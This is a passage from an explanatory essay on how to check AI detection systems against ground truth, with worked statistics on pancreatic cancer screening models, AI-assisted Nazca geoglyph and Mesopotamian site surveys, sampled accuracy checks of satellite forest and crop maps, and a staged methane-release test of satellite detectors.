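In the early figures, about 1.7% of alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, or 8% of the alerts that doctors thought worth following up. If all the other alerts were false, PANDA's specificity was about 99.2%, which is close to the middle row of the invented example. The patients had come in with complaints such as bloating or nausea, and several of their scans had raised no concern until PANDA flagged them.

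Doctors dismissed about 1,100 alerts after reviewing them, and neither article says what happened to those patients later. In reviewing the scans again, the doctors could have missed tumours that only PANDA could detect. Some of the 300 may have had no further tests, because the hospital lacks the staff to contact everyone. Zhu Kelei, who heads its pancreatic department, says some people may also refuse because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. There is no count of cancers among the patients PANDA cleared, so its sensitivity in Ningbo is unknown.

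The August figures imply about 60 more cancers from 60,000 more scans, a rate more than seven times that of the first 180,000. The hospital has opened a clinic for the early detection of pancreatic cancer, which may have attracted patients at higher risk. The two articles may also have counted different things. Without the number of alerts, readers can't tell from the new total whether PANDA became more accurate.

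### When further tests find nothing

In the invented hospital with 99% specificity, 1,024 people are flagged and 24 of them have cancer. Suppose they all have a more detailed scan that detects 18 of the 24 cancers and raises no false alarms. Of the 1,006 people with clear results, 6 still have cancer, or about 0.6%. That risk is low, but it is 20 times the rate among everyone the hospital scanned. If the tumours were so small that the second scan found only 6 of them, the risk after a clear result would be 1.8%, compared with 2.3% before the scan.

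More generally, if *s* is the sensitivity of the follow-up test and *t* its specificity:

odds of cancer after a clear test = odds before it × (1 − *s*) / *t*

A negative test is good evidence against a flag only if the test would probably have found the tumour. PANDA was trained on tumours that show up on scans with dye, so such a scan is a fair check of its flags. REDMOD is meant to detect cancers that experts cannot see. Even when its flag is correct, a doctor should expect the scan to look normal, and a biopsy needle has no visible target. Goenka suggests closer monitoring, molecular imaging or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat to take tissue, but acknowledges that nobody has defined how to settle these cases.

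A clear result for one flagged patient is not a reason for an overseer to lose confidence in the system, since most flags are false even when it works as advertised. With a positive predictive value of 2.3%, there is nearly a one in ten chance that none of the first 100 flagged patients has cancer. As with the heart models, the overseer needs to fix a follow-up period in advance and compare how many flagged and unflagged people develop the disease within it.

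Three years is a reasonable minimum follow-up for a model like REDMOD. Of the 219 people in the Mayo collection who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, 60% got the diagnosis more than a year after the scan and about a quarter more than two years after it. The two-year follow-up of PANDA's healthy patients would have been too short to catch the diagnoses made after two years. Even three years may miss some, because the collection only includes scans from roughly the three years before diagnosis.

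Longer follow-up includes cancers that did not exist at the time of the scan. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (2025) describes models that use the texture of the pancreas and its main duct. A prediction ten years ahead may well reflect risk rather than an existing tumour. An overseer could test this by checking when the additional cancers appear. If a model detects existing tumours, flagged people should have many more diagnoses than others in the first few years, and the difference should then shrink. The difference should persist if the model detects a lasting risk instead.

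### What the archive leaves out

Researchers' choice of old scans can make the task easier than it would be in a hospital. For most of their tests, Cao and colleagues excluded patients with acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, though emergency departments see such patients. After trying PANDA on consecutive patients, the developers had to train it to recognise the disease. In the first group of those patients, 80 of 156 false alarms came from other diseases in or around the pancreas.

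Choosing controls with three years of clean records also excludes people who died, moved away or stopped seeing a doctor. The two groups may also have been scanned for different reasons. Some of the future cancer patients may have gone to hospital with pain or weight loss already caused by the tumour. If the controls came for other reasons, such as kidney stones or injuries, a model could learn to recognise differences between the groups that have nothing to do with cancer.

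Differences in scanners and settings cause a similar problem. If a cancer centre provided the cancer scans and an ordinary hospital provided the others, a model could score well by recognising the scanner. Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this by using similar scanning methods for both groups, and the Mayo researchers matched scan dates. Even with matching, a model that worked on images from ten-year-old scanners may do worse on current ones. The patients may also differ. Cao and colleagues had limited data from outside East Asia, and the Mayo researchers acknowledge that their patients were not ethnically diverse.

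An archive also cannot show whether finding the cancer earlier would have helped. Nobody received REDMOD's warnings, so they led to no treatment. Cao and colleagues invited patients for an MRI if they had newly flagged lesions that doctors had not since found. Only one came, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Surgeons removed a small tumour of a less aggressive type from this patient.

Survival figures can make early detection look better than it is. 夏 reports that in a Shanghai trial, 90% of patients in the screened group survived for a year, compared with 49% in the control group. A woman diagnosed because of symptoms might die nine months later. If a model had found her cancer 475 days before that diagnosis, she would have lived about two years after detection even if earlier treatment did not extend her life. Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours, because they are present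 for longer before they cause symptoms. A fairer test would compare deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone not offered it.

The Mayo researchers are preparing a study called AI-PACED, in which doctors will use the model's results when caring for high-risk patients. According to FOX 9, the study will measure early detection, false positives and clinical outcomes.

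### When a warning changes the outcome

Once doctors act on a flag, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for any prediction that informs a decision. Each patient has one outcome if doctors treat her and another if they don't, but the records can contain only one.

If PANDA flags a tumour and a surgeon removes it, a pathologist can examine the tissue and confirm that the tumour was there. After the surgery, though, nobody can check a claim about what the tumour would have done. The first Ningbo patient in Wang's article, a retired bricklayer named Qiu Sijun, had a neuroendocrine tumour, which is rarer and usually less aggressive than ductal adenocarcinoma. Zhu says that AI saved the lives of the patients it flagged, and he is probably right about some of them. But there is no way to know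 whether Qiu's tumour would have killed him or was overdiagnosed.

A prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it and prevented the outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 patients as likely to develop sepsis, and 300 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors give all 1,000 antibiotics, which prevent two-thirds of the cases. Only 100 patients develop sepsis, so the model's measured positive predictive value is 10%, when it would have been 30% without treatment.

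If *p* is the share of flagged patients who would become ill without treatment, *a* the share whom doctors treat and *e* the share of cases that treatment prevents, then:

recorded positive predictive value = *p* × (1 − *a* × *e*)

This assumes that doctors treat flagged patients regardless of how ill they are. If they treated only half of the 1,000, the recorded figure would be 20%. An overseer who saw the figure fall from 20% to 10% might conclude that the model was deteriorating, when doctors had started to follow its warnings. A developer who retrained the model on those records would teach it that patients like these are at low risk, and the next version might not warn about them.

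A developer could also make the opposite mistake and explain every false alarm by saying that treatment had prevented the illness. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that accurate systems sometimes fail to improve people's lives once in use, and argue for judging them by their effect on decisions and outcomes. A developer therefore can't assume that acting on a system's flags helps patients just because the system did well on old scans.

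A trial like EAGLE, which randomly assigned doctors to see the flags or not, can separate these explanations, because the patients whose doctors don't see the flags show how often the predictions come true when nobody acts on them. This design is harder to justify for pancreatic cancer, because a hidden flag may mark a tumour that surgeons could still remove. Researchers would need to run the trial while there is real doubt about whether showing the flags helps patients.

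Old scans are useful for testing REDMOD because its flags cannot have influenced what later happened to the patients. If hospitals start to act on such flags routinely, the flags will affect patients' outcomes, and developers will have fewer recent scans with outcomes independent of the system on which to test the next version.

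## Archaeological sites: walking to the places a model picked out

Visiting a place that a model marked doesn't change whether people built something there 2,000 years ago, whereas a surgeon who acts on a model's warning changes what happens to the patient. The visit also doesn't require a biopsy or years of follow-up. The main limit is labour, because a model can mark far more places than anyone can reach, so someone has to choose which ones to visit.

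### Nazca: 47,410 suggestions and 303 new figures

The Nazca geoglyphs are pictures and lines that people made on the desert floor of southern Peru at least 2,000 years ago by moving stones and gravel. The famous ones are giant outlines of animals, but others, called relief-type geoglyphs, are smaller and much harder to see. Archaeology magazine's *Nazca Ghost Glyphs* describes the most recent finds as "now almost invisible".

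*AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) describes using a neural network to search the whole Nazca region for more figurative geoglyphs, the ones that depict something. Archaeologists had taken nearly a century to find 430 of them, which is very little material for training a network. According to heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs*, the researchers started with a network trained on nature photographs, tuned it on the known geoglyphs and split each example into smaller, reusable pieces. The network mapped how likely each spot was to contain a geoglyph.

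People then narrowed down its suggestions in stages.

| Stage | Places left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests locations | 47,410 | – |
| Archaeologists screen the photographs | 1,309 | They rejected 46,101 by eye |
| The team visits candidates | 341 | 968 had to wait |
| The team confirms a new figure | 178 | 163 visits did not confirm one |

(The 341 is the 1,309 candidates minus the 968 that Yamagata University's press release of the same title (2024) lists as remaining. The last row assumes that each of the 178 figures came from its own candidate.)

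The team announced 303 new figures, more than the 178 in the table. According to Good News Network, quoting CNN, the model had suggested 178 of the figures individually, another 66 belonged to groups the AI had discovered, and the team found the other 59 during fieldwork without AI.

Screening the photographs took 1,200 hours of labour and the field survey took 1,440, which fits the total of more than 2,600 hours in Smithsonian magazine's *See Newly Discovered Nazca Drawings That Depict Llamas, Human Sacrifices and More*. The screening took about a minute and a half per suggested location, and the survey took more than four hours per candidate visited. Without the screening, visiting all 47,410 locations at the same pace would have taken about 200,000 hours.

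Yamagata University calls the result a 16-fold increase in the rate of discovery. Researchers examining aerial images found 18.7 figures a year between 2004 and 2020, according to Archaeology magazine, and 303 is about 16 times that. But 59 of the 303 were found without the AI, and leaving them out lowers the increase to 13-fold.

### Figures that only the model could see

Of the 341 candidates visited after the screening, 178 (52%) proved to be real. This is the positive predictive value of the model and the archaeologists together. For the model alone, the survey shows only that at least 178 of its 47,410 suggestions (0.4%) were right. The true figure is surely higher, because most of the candidates that passed the screening had not yet been visited, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what lies at the 46,101 rejected locations.

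The archaeologists were probably right about nearly all the locations they rejected. But if only 1% of those had a real figure, that would be 461 figures, more than the whole expedition found.

The survey shows that the model can direct people's attention to faint figures in a huge set of photographs. It could not have shown that the model sees things people can't, because every figure that the model suggested and the team confirmed had first looked plausible to a person. A figure that only the model could see would have looked like bare desert to the archaeologist screening the photograph, who would have rejected the location. Any evidence of superhuman perception would be among those rejected locations, which nobody visited.

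Radiologists in MASAI also dismissed flags, but a tumour dismissed this way may cause symptoms and be recorded in the cancer registry within two years. If archaeologists wrongly dismiss a geoglyph, the mistake will be discovered only if someone happens to walk past it.

Archaeologists tend to worry more about the opposite error, false alarms. In The Jerusalem Post, the archaeologist Alexandra Karamitrou warns that specialists must check every digital lead on the ground, in case the model has picked out a random disturbance of the soil. The Nazca team ruled out a good number of false alarms among the candidates it visited. But visiting only the places a model marked can't correct for the sites it missed.

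The 59 figures found without AI are the only direct evidence of what the model missed. If we count them and the 66 in groups as misses, the model individually suggested 59% of the new figures. That would be a poor estimate of its sensitivity, because the team mostly walked to places that the model and the archaeologists had both already picked out. Figures that the model overlooked elsewhere in the desert had little chance of being counted.

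### Confirming a figure by looking at it

The field check also relied partly on visual judgment. National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* describes the team examining candidates on site and using drone photography to verify them. heise online notes that the figures are sometimes hard to recognise in the drone images unless someone has drawn in the outlines.

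A visit still provides much better evidence than the original photograph, because a drone flies lower and a person on the ground can see whether the stones look moved. But someone has to judge whether a faint arrangement of stones is a human head, a llama or nothing, much as a pathologist judges a slide. The people judging the stones at Nazca also knew that the model and their colleagues had already picked the spot, whereas the pathologists in PROMIS did not know what the MRI had shown. In a stricter test, several archaeologists would separately judge drone images, including some of unflagged patches of desert.

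Peters, Jambajantsan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale anthropogenic feature detection in the Argentinian Andes*, trained a model on 100 stone enclosures, such as animal pens, and ran it on satellite images of about 1,750 square kilometres of high, rugged country. In several areas the model detected enclosures that the researchers could not confidently make out in the same images. They followed up on these detections rather than discarding them, flying drones over a central part of the region to get sharper pictures and walking to some of the newly detected places.

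This is closer to what an overseer needs, because when people couldn't see anything in the satellite image, the researchers treated that as a reason to get a better image. The Stockholm trial similarly sent women with normal-looking mammograms for MRI. The drones covered only part of the region, though, and half of the training examples were enclosures the researchers had picked out by eye from satellite images. A model trained that way may learn to find faint versions of what people already recognise, but has little chance to learn about enclosures that look different from above.

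### The next 248

The team went back to Nazca in 2023 and 2024. The Art Newspaper (2025) reports that they found 248 more geoglyphs, 160 figurative and 88 geometric. The researchers presented them at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

In 2024, heise online reported that the researchers expected future fieldwork to find at least 248 more figurative geoglyphs among the model's suggestions. The new total is also 248, by coincidence, but only the 160 figurative ones count towards that forecast.

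The forecast implied that about 26% of the 968 remaining candidates would be real, half the rate of the first survey. Sakai's team had ranked the candidates, so it may have visited the most promising ones first. Andina's *Peru's Nasca Lines* puts the number of places still to be visited at more than 500, but also quotes Sakai as saying over 600. The team would then have visited roughly 370 to 470 candidates in the second round. If all 160 figurative geoglyphs came from those candidates, 34% to 43% of the candidates visited were real, which is better than forecast. The team probably found some of the 160 by other means, as in the first round, so the true rate may be lower.

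All of these candidates had passed the archaeologists' screening, so visiting the remaining 500 or 600 of the 1,309 will not test any of the rejected locations.

### Two valleys where walkers had covered the ground

Archaeologists can find out what an image search misses by comparing its results with a full-coverage survey of the same area, in which people walk all of it in parallel lines and record everything they find.

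Snyder and Haas (2024), in *Unstructured satellite survey detects up to 20% of archaeological sites*, used three surveys from the Moquegua and Sama valleys in southern Peru, in which walkers had recorded 546 sites in 197 square kilometres. Twelve people with some archaeological training then searched satellite images of the same ground, without a time limit, and marked every site they could see. Snyder and Haas offer the results as a baseline for judging AI models, though they did not test one.

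On average, the twelve found 9.3% of the sites, and the best found 20%. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the area is desert with few plants to hide anything and some of its ancient buildings are large. But many archaeological sites are only scatters of broken pottery or stone tools, which are visible to someone on foot but not in satellite images.

The individual results show how little a searcher's correct marks say about the sites he or she missed.

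| Searcher | Sites found | Wrong marks | Share of marks that were right | Share of the 546 sites found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student (no. 7) | 72 | 1 | 99% | 13% |
| PhD archaeologist (no. 10) | 107 | 29 | 79% | 20% |
| Graduate student (no. 6) | 92 | 66 | 58% | 17% |
| Undergraduate (no. 2) | 6 | 1 | 86% | 1% |

If nobody had surveyed these valleys and a team visited only the places that the searchers marked, it could fill in every column except the last. Searcher 7 would look almost perfect, with 72 of 73 marks correct, and the results would not show the 474 sites that this searcher missed. The undergraduate would look more reliable than the PhD archaeologist, who found almost 18 times as many sites.

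An AI model checked in the same way could get the same undeserved praise. Testing it on known sites is better, but the result depends on how archaeologists found them. Snyder and Haas cite an automated survey of northern Mesopotamia that found 70% to 90% of known sites, but nearly 40% of its detections were false. If people first noticed many of the known sites from the air, a high score mostly shows that the model can find sites that people can also spot from above. Records from surveys on foot are a harder test because they can include sites that aren't visible from above.

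Full coverage of one place can also help interpret searches elsewhere. If a searcher finds a share *s* of the sites in a surveyed valley and then finds *n* sites in a similar valley that nobody has walked, the second valley should have about *n*/*s* sites. For a highly trained searcher who finds 100 sites, Snyder and Haas estimate a true total of between 454 and 588. For a searcher of unknown experience, their range is 555 to 10,000, which they concede is not much help. The method also can't show where the missed sites are.

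### Mistakes in the walkers' records

Snyder and Haas counted a mark as correct if it fell within 118 metres of a recorded site, to allow for errors in the maps. Circles with that radius around all 546 sites would cover at most 12% of the area, so random marks would rarely have counted as correct. About three-quarters of the searchers' marks were correct by this measure, so few of those can have been luck.

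The false positives are less certain. A mark counted as one if no site was recorded nearby, which assumes that the walkers missed nothing. Snyder and Haas think this assumption is safe because the surveys were intensive and the ground was bare. The walkers were 8 metres apart in one survey and 30 metres apart in another, but the report of the largest survey, which supplied 431 of the 546 sites, doesn't describe its methods. The surveys also left out agricultural features, such as old fields, because they are hard to date. A searcher who correctly marked an ancient field would therefore have been counted as wrong, as a correct flag could be in PI-CAI.

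Surveyors on foot can also miss things. Peters and colleagues mention that people on foot often don't recognise faint irrigation channels. *Geoglyphs and formative-period activity in the middle Chillón Valley, Peru* draws on a full-coverage survey in another valley and warns that the chance of detecting a feature may have varied even within the surveyed area.

A better instrument can sometimes replace a survey on foot. In the Amazon, *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* used lidar, which maps the ground with laser pulses from the air. The lidar revealed many more banked enclosures without ditches than the researchers had expected, because these are hard to detect in satellite images. Lidar measures height instead of colour, so it can reveal an earthwork that blends into its surroundings in a photograph.

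Yamagata University says that surveying the whole Nazca Pampa on foot would take a "prohibitive" amount of time. The university puts the area at 400 square kilometres, so walkers 8 metres apart would cover 50,000 kilometres in total. At 3 kilometres an hour, that would take roughly 16,700 hours, not counting stops to record anything. This is nearly 12 times as long as the first field survey took, but less than a tenth of the time needed to visit every suggestion. Walking only a random selection of plots would take far less time. Complete coverage of even a small area would have given the team a fair count of the figures that the model and the archaeologists had both missed, which hundreds of visits to chosen candidates could not provide.

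### Abu Ghraib: when the site has gone

A field visit works only if the ground still holds the evidence. In the district of Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, it often doesn't.

Pistola, Orrù and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ming backwards*, looked in Abu Ghraib for tells, which are mounds of debris that build up where people live in the same place for centuries. Because the landscape has changed so much, they used CORONA images, taken by American spy satellites between 1960 and 1972. They had already trained a network on 4,934 outlines of sites elsewhere in southern Mesopotamia. They retrained it on 208 images from Abu Ghraib, 88 of which showed a potential tell that they had identified remotely. The other 120 were centred on random points with no known tell.

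The retrained model identified sites with an accuracy of about 90%. The area shared by its outlines and the archaeologists' outlines was more than 85% of the total area the two covered. The model also picked out four sites that archaeologists had not found by traditional methods, and the team confirmed all four in the field.

The 90% figure is uncertain because any test set drawn from 208 images must be very small. If the researchers had held back a fifth of the images for testing, for example, 90% would mean about 38 right out of 42, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%. Also, if an image without a known tell contained a mound that nobody had noticed, training on it would have taught the model to ignore the mound, and testing on it would have counted finding the mound as an error.

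The four new sites are better evidence because the model made its predictions before the field check. They do not prove superhuman perception, though. Pistola and colleagues say they aimed to have archaeologists confirm a prediction before checking it on the ground, so a mound the archaeologists did not recognize might have gone unvisited here too.

The same fieldwork showed that farming, canal digging and building had completely destroyed 38% of the area's sites. Another 23% had lost more than half of their area, and only 38% kept more than half.

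A failed visit is hard to interpret because the site may have vanished since the image was taken. Suppose a model marks 100 places on images from the 1960s, and 80 of them were tells at the time. If 38% of those tells have since vanished without trace, visitors will confirm about 50. The model will seem to be right half the time, even though 80% of the places it marked were tells when the images were taken.

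Successful treatment lowers the recorded accuracy of a medical warning in the same way. For archaeological sites, the drop also varies from place to place, so a model that is good at finding mounds under what is now farmland will look worse than an equally good model that finds them in untouched desert. Some flattened mounds may leave broken pottery in the soil, which would reduce the problem, but a canal or a housing estate can remove or cover the pottery too.

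As with the heart models, an overseer has to decide which claim to test. A visit today directly tests only whether a site is there now, and a mound that stood in 1967 may since have been destroyed. To check whether the mound was there in 1967, the best substitute for a visit is a separate record from before it was destroyed. The Abu Ghraib researchers had such a record, a set of US Army maps from 1942, but they had also used the maps to find the 88 potential tells. The maps could have served as an independent check only if the researchers had set them aside until the model had made its predictions. Without a separate record, people can only look at the old satellite image again.

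Waiting usually makes a medical outcome clearer, since a tumour either appears or doesn't, but it gives ploughs, floods and builders more time to destroy an archaeological site. The Nazca photographs date from 2015, according to a news article quoted in Language Log's *Nazca lines*, so the first field teams arrived about seven years after they were taken, and hundreds of candidates have gone unvisited for longer. Yamagata University plans to use lidar to identify the geoglyphs most at risk from severe floods. The data could also help the team decide which remaining candidates to visit first.

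## Satellite maps of forests, crops and methane: sampled and staged ground checks

The Nazca team visited places that the model and the archaeologists had already picked, so it learned little about what both had missed. People who map forests and crops from satellites face the same shortage of labour on a larger scale, because a map can have millions of pixels and a crew may manage only a few hundred visits. They usually choose the places at random and include some where the map shows nothing of interest.

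### A few hundred plots for ten million pixels

*Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard advice on how to do this. Its main requirement is a probability sample, in which every place on the map has some chance of selection and the surveyors know that chance for each place they select. This rules out visiting only the plots near a road.

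When the thing of interest is rare, most plots in a simple random sample will miss it. If a map shows forest loss on 2% of a region, only about eight of 400 random plots will fall in the mapped loss. Surveyors therefore divide the map into strata, such as "mapped as loss" and "mapped as stable", and pick plots at random within each. For an example map of 10 million pixels, each 30 metres square, Olofsson and colleagues calculate that 641 sample points would be enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about two percentage points, and the size of the map hardly affects that number.

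Suppose a map covers 1,000,000 hectares and shows 20,000 of them as lost forest. Crews visit 100 random plots in the area mapped as lost and 300 in the rest.

| | Area on the map (hectares) | Plots visited | Plots truly lost | Estimated loss (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as loss | 20,000 | 100 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Mapped as stable | 980,000 | 300 | 3 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 400 | 83 | 25,800 |

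In general, let *A* be the total area, *W*ᵢ the share of the map in stratum *i*, *n*ᵢ the number of plots visited there and *p*ᵢ the share of those plots that were truly lost. Then:

estimated loss = *A* × Σ *W*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

standard error = *A* × √[Σ *W*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*ᵢ − 1)]

The standard error is about 5,700 hectares, so the 95% interval extends about 11,200 hectares (1.96 standard errors) either way, from 14,600 to 37,000 hectares. The weighting works like the Begg and Greenes correction, but because the plots are chosen at random, it doesn't require assuming that the checked places resemble the unchecked ones.

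The same visits give the map's accuracy. Its positive predictive value, which mapmakers call user's accuracy, is 80%. Its sensitivity, or producer's accuracy, is 62% (16,000 of 25,800 hectares). Its overall accuracy is 98.6%, only slightly better than the 97.4% that a map showing no loss anywhere would score.

### Three plots that decide the answer

The three lost plots in the stable area account for 38% of the estimated loss because each represents about 3,270 hectares, while a plot in the mapped loss area represents 200. The stable area also accounts for 98% of the estimate's variance (the square of its standard error). The estimate would have been about 22,500 hectares if the crews had found two lost plots there, and 35,600 if they had found six.

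Finding no lost plots in the stable area would have been worse. If 1% of that area is lost, 300 random plots will miss all of it about one time in twenty. The formula would then give 16,000 hectares, plus or minus 1,600, a narrow interval that excludes the true figure. The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation among the visited plots, and plots that all look stable show none. A careful surveyor would add that finding 0 lost plots out of 300 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 1%, or 9,800 hectares.

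Even with three lost plots, the interval is only approximate. An exact calculation for 3 out of 300 puts the missed loss between about 2,000 and 28,000 hectares. The true total could therefore be well above 37,000, but it is unlikely to be as low as 14,600.

Moving visits from one stratum to the other changes which question the survey answers well. The table assumes 400 visits and the same shares of lost plots as before.

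| Plots in mapped loss | Plots in stable area | Margin on positive predictive value | Margin on total loss (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 370 | ±15 points | ±10,400 |
| 100 | 300 | ±8 points | ±11,200 |
| 200 | 200 | ±6 points | ±13,600 |
| 300 | 100 | ±5 points | ±19,200 |

A developer who wants to show that the map's detections are real will favour the bottom row, which gives the least information about what the map missed. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) makes the general point that a sample designed to measure user's accuracy may be a poor one for estimating area. Olofsson and colleagues suggest a compromise: place 50 to 100 plots in each rare class and divide the rest among the common classes in proportion to their area.

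Visiting more plots narrows the margin of error slowly. Halving the margin on total loss would take about 1,200 plots in the stable area instead of 300, and reducing it to a tenth of the estimate would take about 8,800. The MASAI trial had the same difficulty with interval cancers.

Surveyors can sometimes improve the estimate by grouping places where the model was uncertain into a third stratum and visiting more of them. If most of the missed loss is there, each lost plot they find represents a smaller area, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample. The extra stratum doesn't help with losses in places the model confidently classified as unchanged, so surveyors still have to visit some of those.

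### Correcting the model's average

A related method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), corrects the model's average prediction over a large unchecked set by subtracting its average error on a small random sample that someone has checked.

Suppose a model examines satellite images of 100,000 fields and labels 40% of them as maize. Inspectors visit another 400 fields, chosen at random from the same region. The model labelled 168 of these as maize, but 28 of the 168 grow something else, and 8 of the fields it labelled as other crops grow maize. So 148 of the 400 fields, or 37%, grow maize, while the model labelled 42% as maize, which is five points too high. Subtracting those five points from the original 40% gives an estimate of 35% for the 100,000 fields.

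With *N* unchecked fields and *n* checked ones:

estimate = average prediction on the *N* fields − average of (prediction − truth) on the *n* fields

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the predictions / *N*)

In this example the margin is ±2.9 percentage points. The 400 visits alone would have given 37% with a margin of ±4.7 points, and the inspectors would have needed about 1,050 visits to match the combined method's margin.

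Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already know this formula for an average as the "difference estimator", and extend the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. The interval is valid however bad the model is, because a bad model's large errors in the checked sample widen the interval. But the checked fields must represent the unchecked ones and must not have been used to train the model.

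The method saves work only if the model's errors are smaller than the natural variation in what it predicts. If the unchecked set is very large, and false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, the model's error rate must be below *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of places with the condition. That limit is about 23% for maize, found in 37% of places, and about 1% for a condition found in 1% of places.

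A model can fail this test and still look accurate. Suppose it detects 70% of a condition present in 1% of places and raises false alarms in 1.7% of all places. It is right 98% of the time, but using it this way would make the interval about 40% wider than ignoring it would. The method can also do worse than the visits alone when the unchecked set is small. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, which it can lower when they add more noise than information.

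The forest map is in between. With 400 plots chosen at random from the whole region, visits alone would give a margin of about ±15,500 hectares. Correcting the map's average would reduce it to about ±11,500, almost the same as the ±11,200 from stratified sampling. The correction can't do much better because it also relies on the few plots where the map missed a loss.

In tests on real forest data, model predictions moderately reduce the number of labels needed. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, 21 labelled places in the Amazon were enough to reach a conclusion about deforestation that took 35 without the model. *PPI++* uses 1,596 randomly sampled Amazon locations, with predictions from a model that compares tree cover in 2000 and 2015. A more recent refinement, *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), makes the interval for the Amazon's deforestation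 rate 9.0% narrower than *PPI++* does when both have 800 labels. *PPI++* would need roughly 970 labels to match it.

Training a model also takes labels that could have been used to check it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) splits the labelled places into ten groups, trains on nine and measures the errors on the tenth, repeating this until every group has served as the check. On 3,192 labelled Amazon locations, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting aside a tenth of the labels for training.

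These methods all estimate a total or an average, so an official who wants to know whether a particular farmer cleared a particular hillside still has to send someone to look.

### Labels from sharper images

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* describes the benefit as fewer field visits, but the mathematics requires only a trusted label for each sampled place. In remote sensing, that label often comes from a person interpreting images on a screen. Olofsson and colleagues list aerial photographs, airborne video, lidar and sharper satellite images as possible sources alongside field plots. They also allow surveyors to label places using the same satellite images that produced the map, as long as the labelling is more accurate than the mapping.

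Labels that people assign by looking at sharper images are also perceptual claims. Checking against a sharper image is still better than looking again at the original, because it contains information the model did not have. When pixels are less than a metre wide, a person may be able to count trees that share one of the original's 30-metre pixels. But if a model correctly detects thinning or disease that people cannot recognise even in the sharper image, the detection will be counted as a false alarm.

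Small labelling errors can have large effects. In the forest example, if the people labelling the plots wrongly marked 1% of truly unchanged plots as lost, this would add about 9,700 hectares to the estimated loss on average, almost as much as all the real loss that the map missed. The statistical margin of error doesn't include such mistakes, because it covers only the chance variation from sampling plots.

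Olofsson and colleagues recommend having several people label the same plots to see how often they differ. They cite a study that used airborne video and required five interpreters to agree before treating a label as correct. As with pathologists, comparing labels catches careless mistakes but not mistakes that everyone makes. A better test is to visit a random share of the labelled plots and correct the labels to match what is there.

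For some questions, though, an image is a better reference than a field visit. Olofsson and colleagues show two satellite images of a forest in Yukon, Canada. On 3 August 2010 smoke is rising from a fire, and by 20 September the forest has burned. Someone visiting several years later could confirm the fire but would have trouble dating it.

### Places out of reach and land that keeps changing

A random sample may include a cliff, a minefield or a plot several days from the nearest road. Olofsson and colleagues accept that some plots will be too dangerous or expensive to visit, but ask surveyors to report how many. A plot that nobody could visit has no chance of being in the sample, so the results do not represent it.

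Suppose crews cannot reach a fifth of the stable area in the forest example. They visit 240 plots in the rest and find forest loss in three. The estimated loss across the land they could reach and the area mapped as loss is again 25,800 hectares, but the total also depends on how much forest was lost in the 196,000 hectares they could not reach.

| Share lost in the unreachable area | Estimated total loss (hectares) |
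|---|---|
| None | 25,800 |
| 1.25%, as in the reachable area | 28,250 |
| 5% | 35,600 |

Plots that surveyors can't reach may have lost less forest than average, because loggers also need roads, or more, because people clearing land illegally may prefer places that inspectors avoid. Surveyors can label these plots from aerial images, which is better than leaving them out, but then different parts of the map have different reference standards.

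Travel makes up much of the cost of fieldwork, and crews can save on it by visiting plots in clusters. But neighbouring plots tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study in which a block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 scattered points.

A map of forest loss is also hard to check on the ground because it compares two dates, and a crew can't go back to the earlier one. Surveyors who want to visit plots at both dates have to guess in advance where change will happen, because the map doesn't exist until the period is over. Otherwise they need an old photograph or record to show that trees once stood on what is now bare ground.

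Crews who visit late also count new changes as map errors. Suppose the example map covers ten years and the crews arrive two years after the second image. If clearing continues at the same pace, they will find about 5,200 hectares of newly lost forest, nearly all of it in the stable area. The estimated loss will rise to about 31,000 hectares, and the map's measured sensitivity will fall from 62% to 52%, although the map is no worse. Regrowth has the opposite effect, because a cleared and replanted plot may look like ordinary young forest.

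### Releasing methane on purpose

A staged test avoids most of these problems because the testers create what the system is supposed to detect, so they know whether it is present and how large it is. Researchers can test methane detection this way by releasing gas in a desert. They can't do the same for cancer detection, because that would mean giving patients tumours.

Methane is a strong, invisible greenhouse gas, and some satellites can detect large leaks of it by measuring the light it absorbs. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test near Casa Grande, Arizona, in October and November 2022. A Stanford University team released natural gas through a flow meter and out of a stack, starting at least 15 minutes before a satellite was due overhead. On some passes, the team released no gas.

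Six teams from companies and universities analysed the satellite data. They knew the exact location of the releases and that the rate would not go much above 1.5 tonnes an hour. They did not know whether any gas would be released during a given satellite pass, or how much. The test was single-blind because the Stanford team knew both.

The reference standard was unusually good. The meters measured the flow to within a fraction of a percent, although the rate varied somewhat during a release. Aircraft surveys of the surrounding area, using instruments more sensitive than any of the satellites, detected no other methane source, so an analyst who reported methane on a pass with no release would almost certainly have been wrong.

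| | Methane released | No methane released |
|---|---|---|
| Team reported methane | 46 | 0 |
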